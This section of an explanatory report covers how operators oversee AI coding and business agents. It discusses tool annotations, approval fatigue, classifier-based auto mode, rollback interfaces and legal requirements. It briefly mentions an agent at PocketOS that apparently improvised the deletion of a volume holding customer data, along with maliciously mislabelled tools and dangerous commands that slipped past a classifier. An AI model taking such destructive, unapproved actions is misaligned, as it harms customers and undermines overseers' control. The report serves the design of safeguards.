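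An operator might save work by having the gate rely on labels that tools already carry. The Model Context Protocol lets a tool's maker mark the tool as read-only, as destructive or as open to the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi converted these annotations into classes for 481 tools and found that the classes differed from the draft labels for 118. For 61 tools, the difference changed whether the agent would have to ask. Compared with the draft labels, the annotations would have removed this requirement for 20 tools and added it for 41.

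We can't tell from these counts which side was right, since a reviewer changed about half of the draft labels he checked. But the annotations have no way to indicate that an action can be compensated. Under the protocol's guidance, operators should not trust the annotations unless they trust their source, since a malicious tool can be labeled read-only.

### How people answer approval requests

Users approve 97% of the permission requests in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most commands are harmless and should be approved, so this rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

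The website Hyrax reports that in a study by Anthropic, human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Testers may pay less attention than people whose own data is at risk, so real users might block more. But that difference doesn't explain the decline within a session as easily. The decline fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people stop looking closely at what they approve.

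A classifier, a program that judges each action in place of the user, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands, and its block rate didn't fall as the session went on. In August 2026, Anthropic made this "auto mode" the default for its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, replacing the earlier default of asking the user. Hyrax notes that Enterprise customers and developers using the API still have to switch it on.

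The classifier still let 116 dangerous commands through. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may allow a risky action if it lacks context about the user's environment. At PocketOS, for example, nothing in the deletion request showed that the volume held customer data. Anthropic continues to recommend using auto mode in isolated environments. It also reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, though keen users may be both more productive and more likely to turn it on.

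People seem to pay more attention when a request covers something they care about. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before it starts work, compared with about 3% of single commands. Some of those rejections must be about design rather than safety, but asking once about a plan probably still gets more thought than asking 50 times about commands. However, a plan can't include actions the agent improvises later, and the PocketOS agent apparently did improvise.

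Another approach is to ask people about results instead of steps. Yang and colleagues built an interface that shows what the user wants to change, what must stay as it is, and what the applications currently display. Someone postponing a meeting can mark a flight booking as protected, and a separate checker then looks at the screen to confirm that the booking hasn't changed. Before a rollback, the interface lists the steps it can restore and flags those it can't.

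In a study with 37 people, participants felt more in control of recovery and trusted the agent more than with a chat interface, though greater trust is useful only if the agent deserves it. The sessions in both conditions replayed the same outcomes, so the study measured how people felt, not whether they prevented more damage.

### Strict gates or wide autonomy

The argument for strict gates begins with the point, made by Kang and colleagues, that one irreversible mistake can undo hours of correct work and no later reasoning can repair it. In Anthropic's sample of public API traffic, 0.8% of tool calls appeared to be irreversible, so a gate that covered only those would make eight requests per 1,000 calls, few enough for a person to read with care. The R0–R4 gate made more than 200 requests per 1,000 calls, partly because the benchmark tasks involved more writing and sending, and partly because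 its rules treat uncertain cases as dangerous.

Approval gates also cause delays. If a service fails at night, an agent that must wait for approval leaves customers without it until someone is awake to respond. For this reason, Chen and colleagues designed STRATUS to work without a person. If people approve nearly everything by habit, the delay adds very little safety.

Supporters of wide autonomy would rather make mistakes easy to undo. An agent that works in a copy with reliable undo can try something, see that it failed and go back. The experiments with STRATUS and AgentRewind support this when the work stays within the boundary where changes can be undone, and neither required a person to approve each step.

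Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but demanding, since somebody has to configure each new capability. An agent that can't reach the internet or the company's mail server also can't do many of the jobs people want agents for. Most of the evidence on these practices comes from test systems. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, found only one relevant study of agent applications in live use.

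The two positions are largely compatible because they are strongest for different actions. Undo works well for files, code and settings that nobody outside has seen, and asking about every edit to them mostly trains people to click "approve". But undo can't recall a leaked document or a payment to a thief. For those actions, a check beforehand is worth the delay, especially if it is rare, shows what will leave the firm's control, and compares the details with a source the agent can't edit. The bookkeeping assistant could sort invoices and draft entries freely in a versioned ledger, while its payment tool accepted only accounts from the locked register.

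This arrangement works only if the boundary between the two kinds of action is actually enforced. Before giving an agent wide freedom, an operator should therefore search the environment for credentials that give access to systems outside it, like the token at PocketOS.

### What official guidance and the law ask for

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released a top ten for AI agents in December 2025. The list includes misuse of tools, abuse of identities and privileges, poisoned memory and failures that spread from one agent to another. OWASP advises developers to give an agent no more autonomy than its task requires, but following the list is voluntary.

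The *AI Risk Management Framework*, published in 2023 by NIST, the US standards institute, predates most current agents, but several of its recommendations fit them. It recommends that organisations decide who is responsible for overriding or switching off a system that behaves outside its intended use. It also recommends that their plans for monitoring a system after release cover incident response, recovery and change management.

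The European Union's AI Act turns some of this advice into legal duties, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or in assessing people's credit. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and Article 14 requires that the people overseeing them be able to intervene or stop them. An ordinary activity log might satisfy Article 12 without containing enough information to trace a bad memory or reverse its effects.

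If a high-risk system continues to learn after release, Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires its developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs. An agent that rereads its own notes has this kind of feedback loop. The Act doesn't define "continue to learn", so it is open to argument whether the phrase covers an agent whose weights stay fixed. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but exempts changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment. A provider could describe in advance how an agent's memory will grow, but could hardly list what the agent will write there.

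Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most of the high-risk duties start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. Providers therefore need to check the amended timetable before they treat these articles as binding. An assistant that pays a small firm's invoices is probably not high-risk in any case, so the firm can largely decide which controls to put on it.
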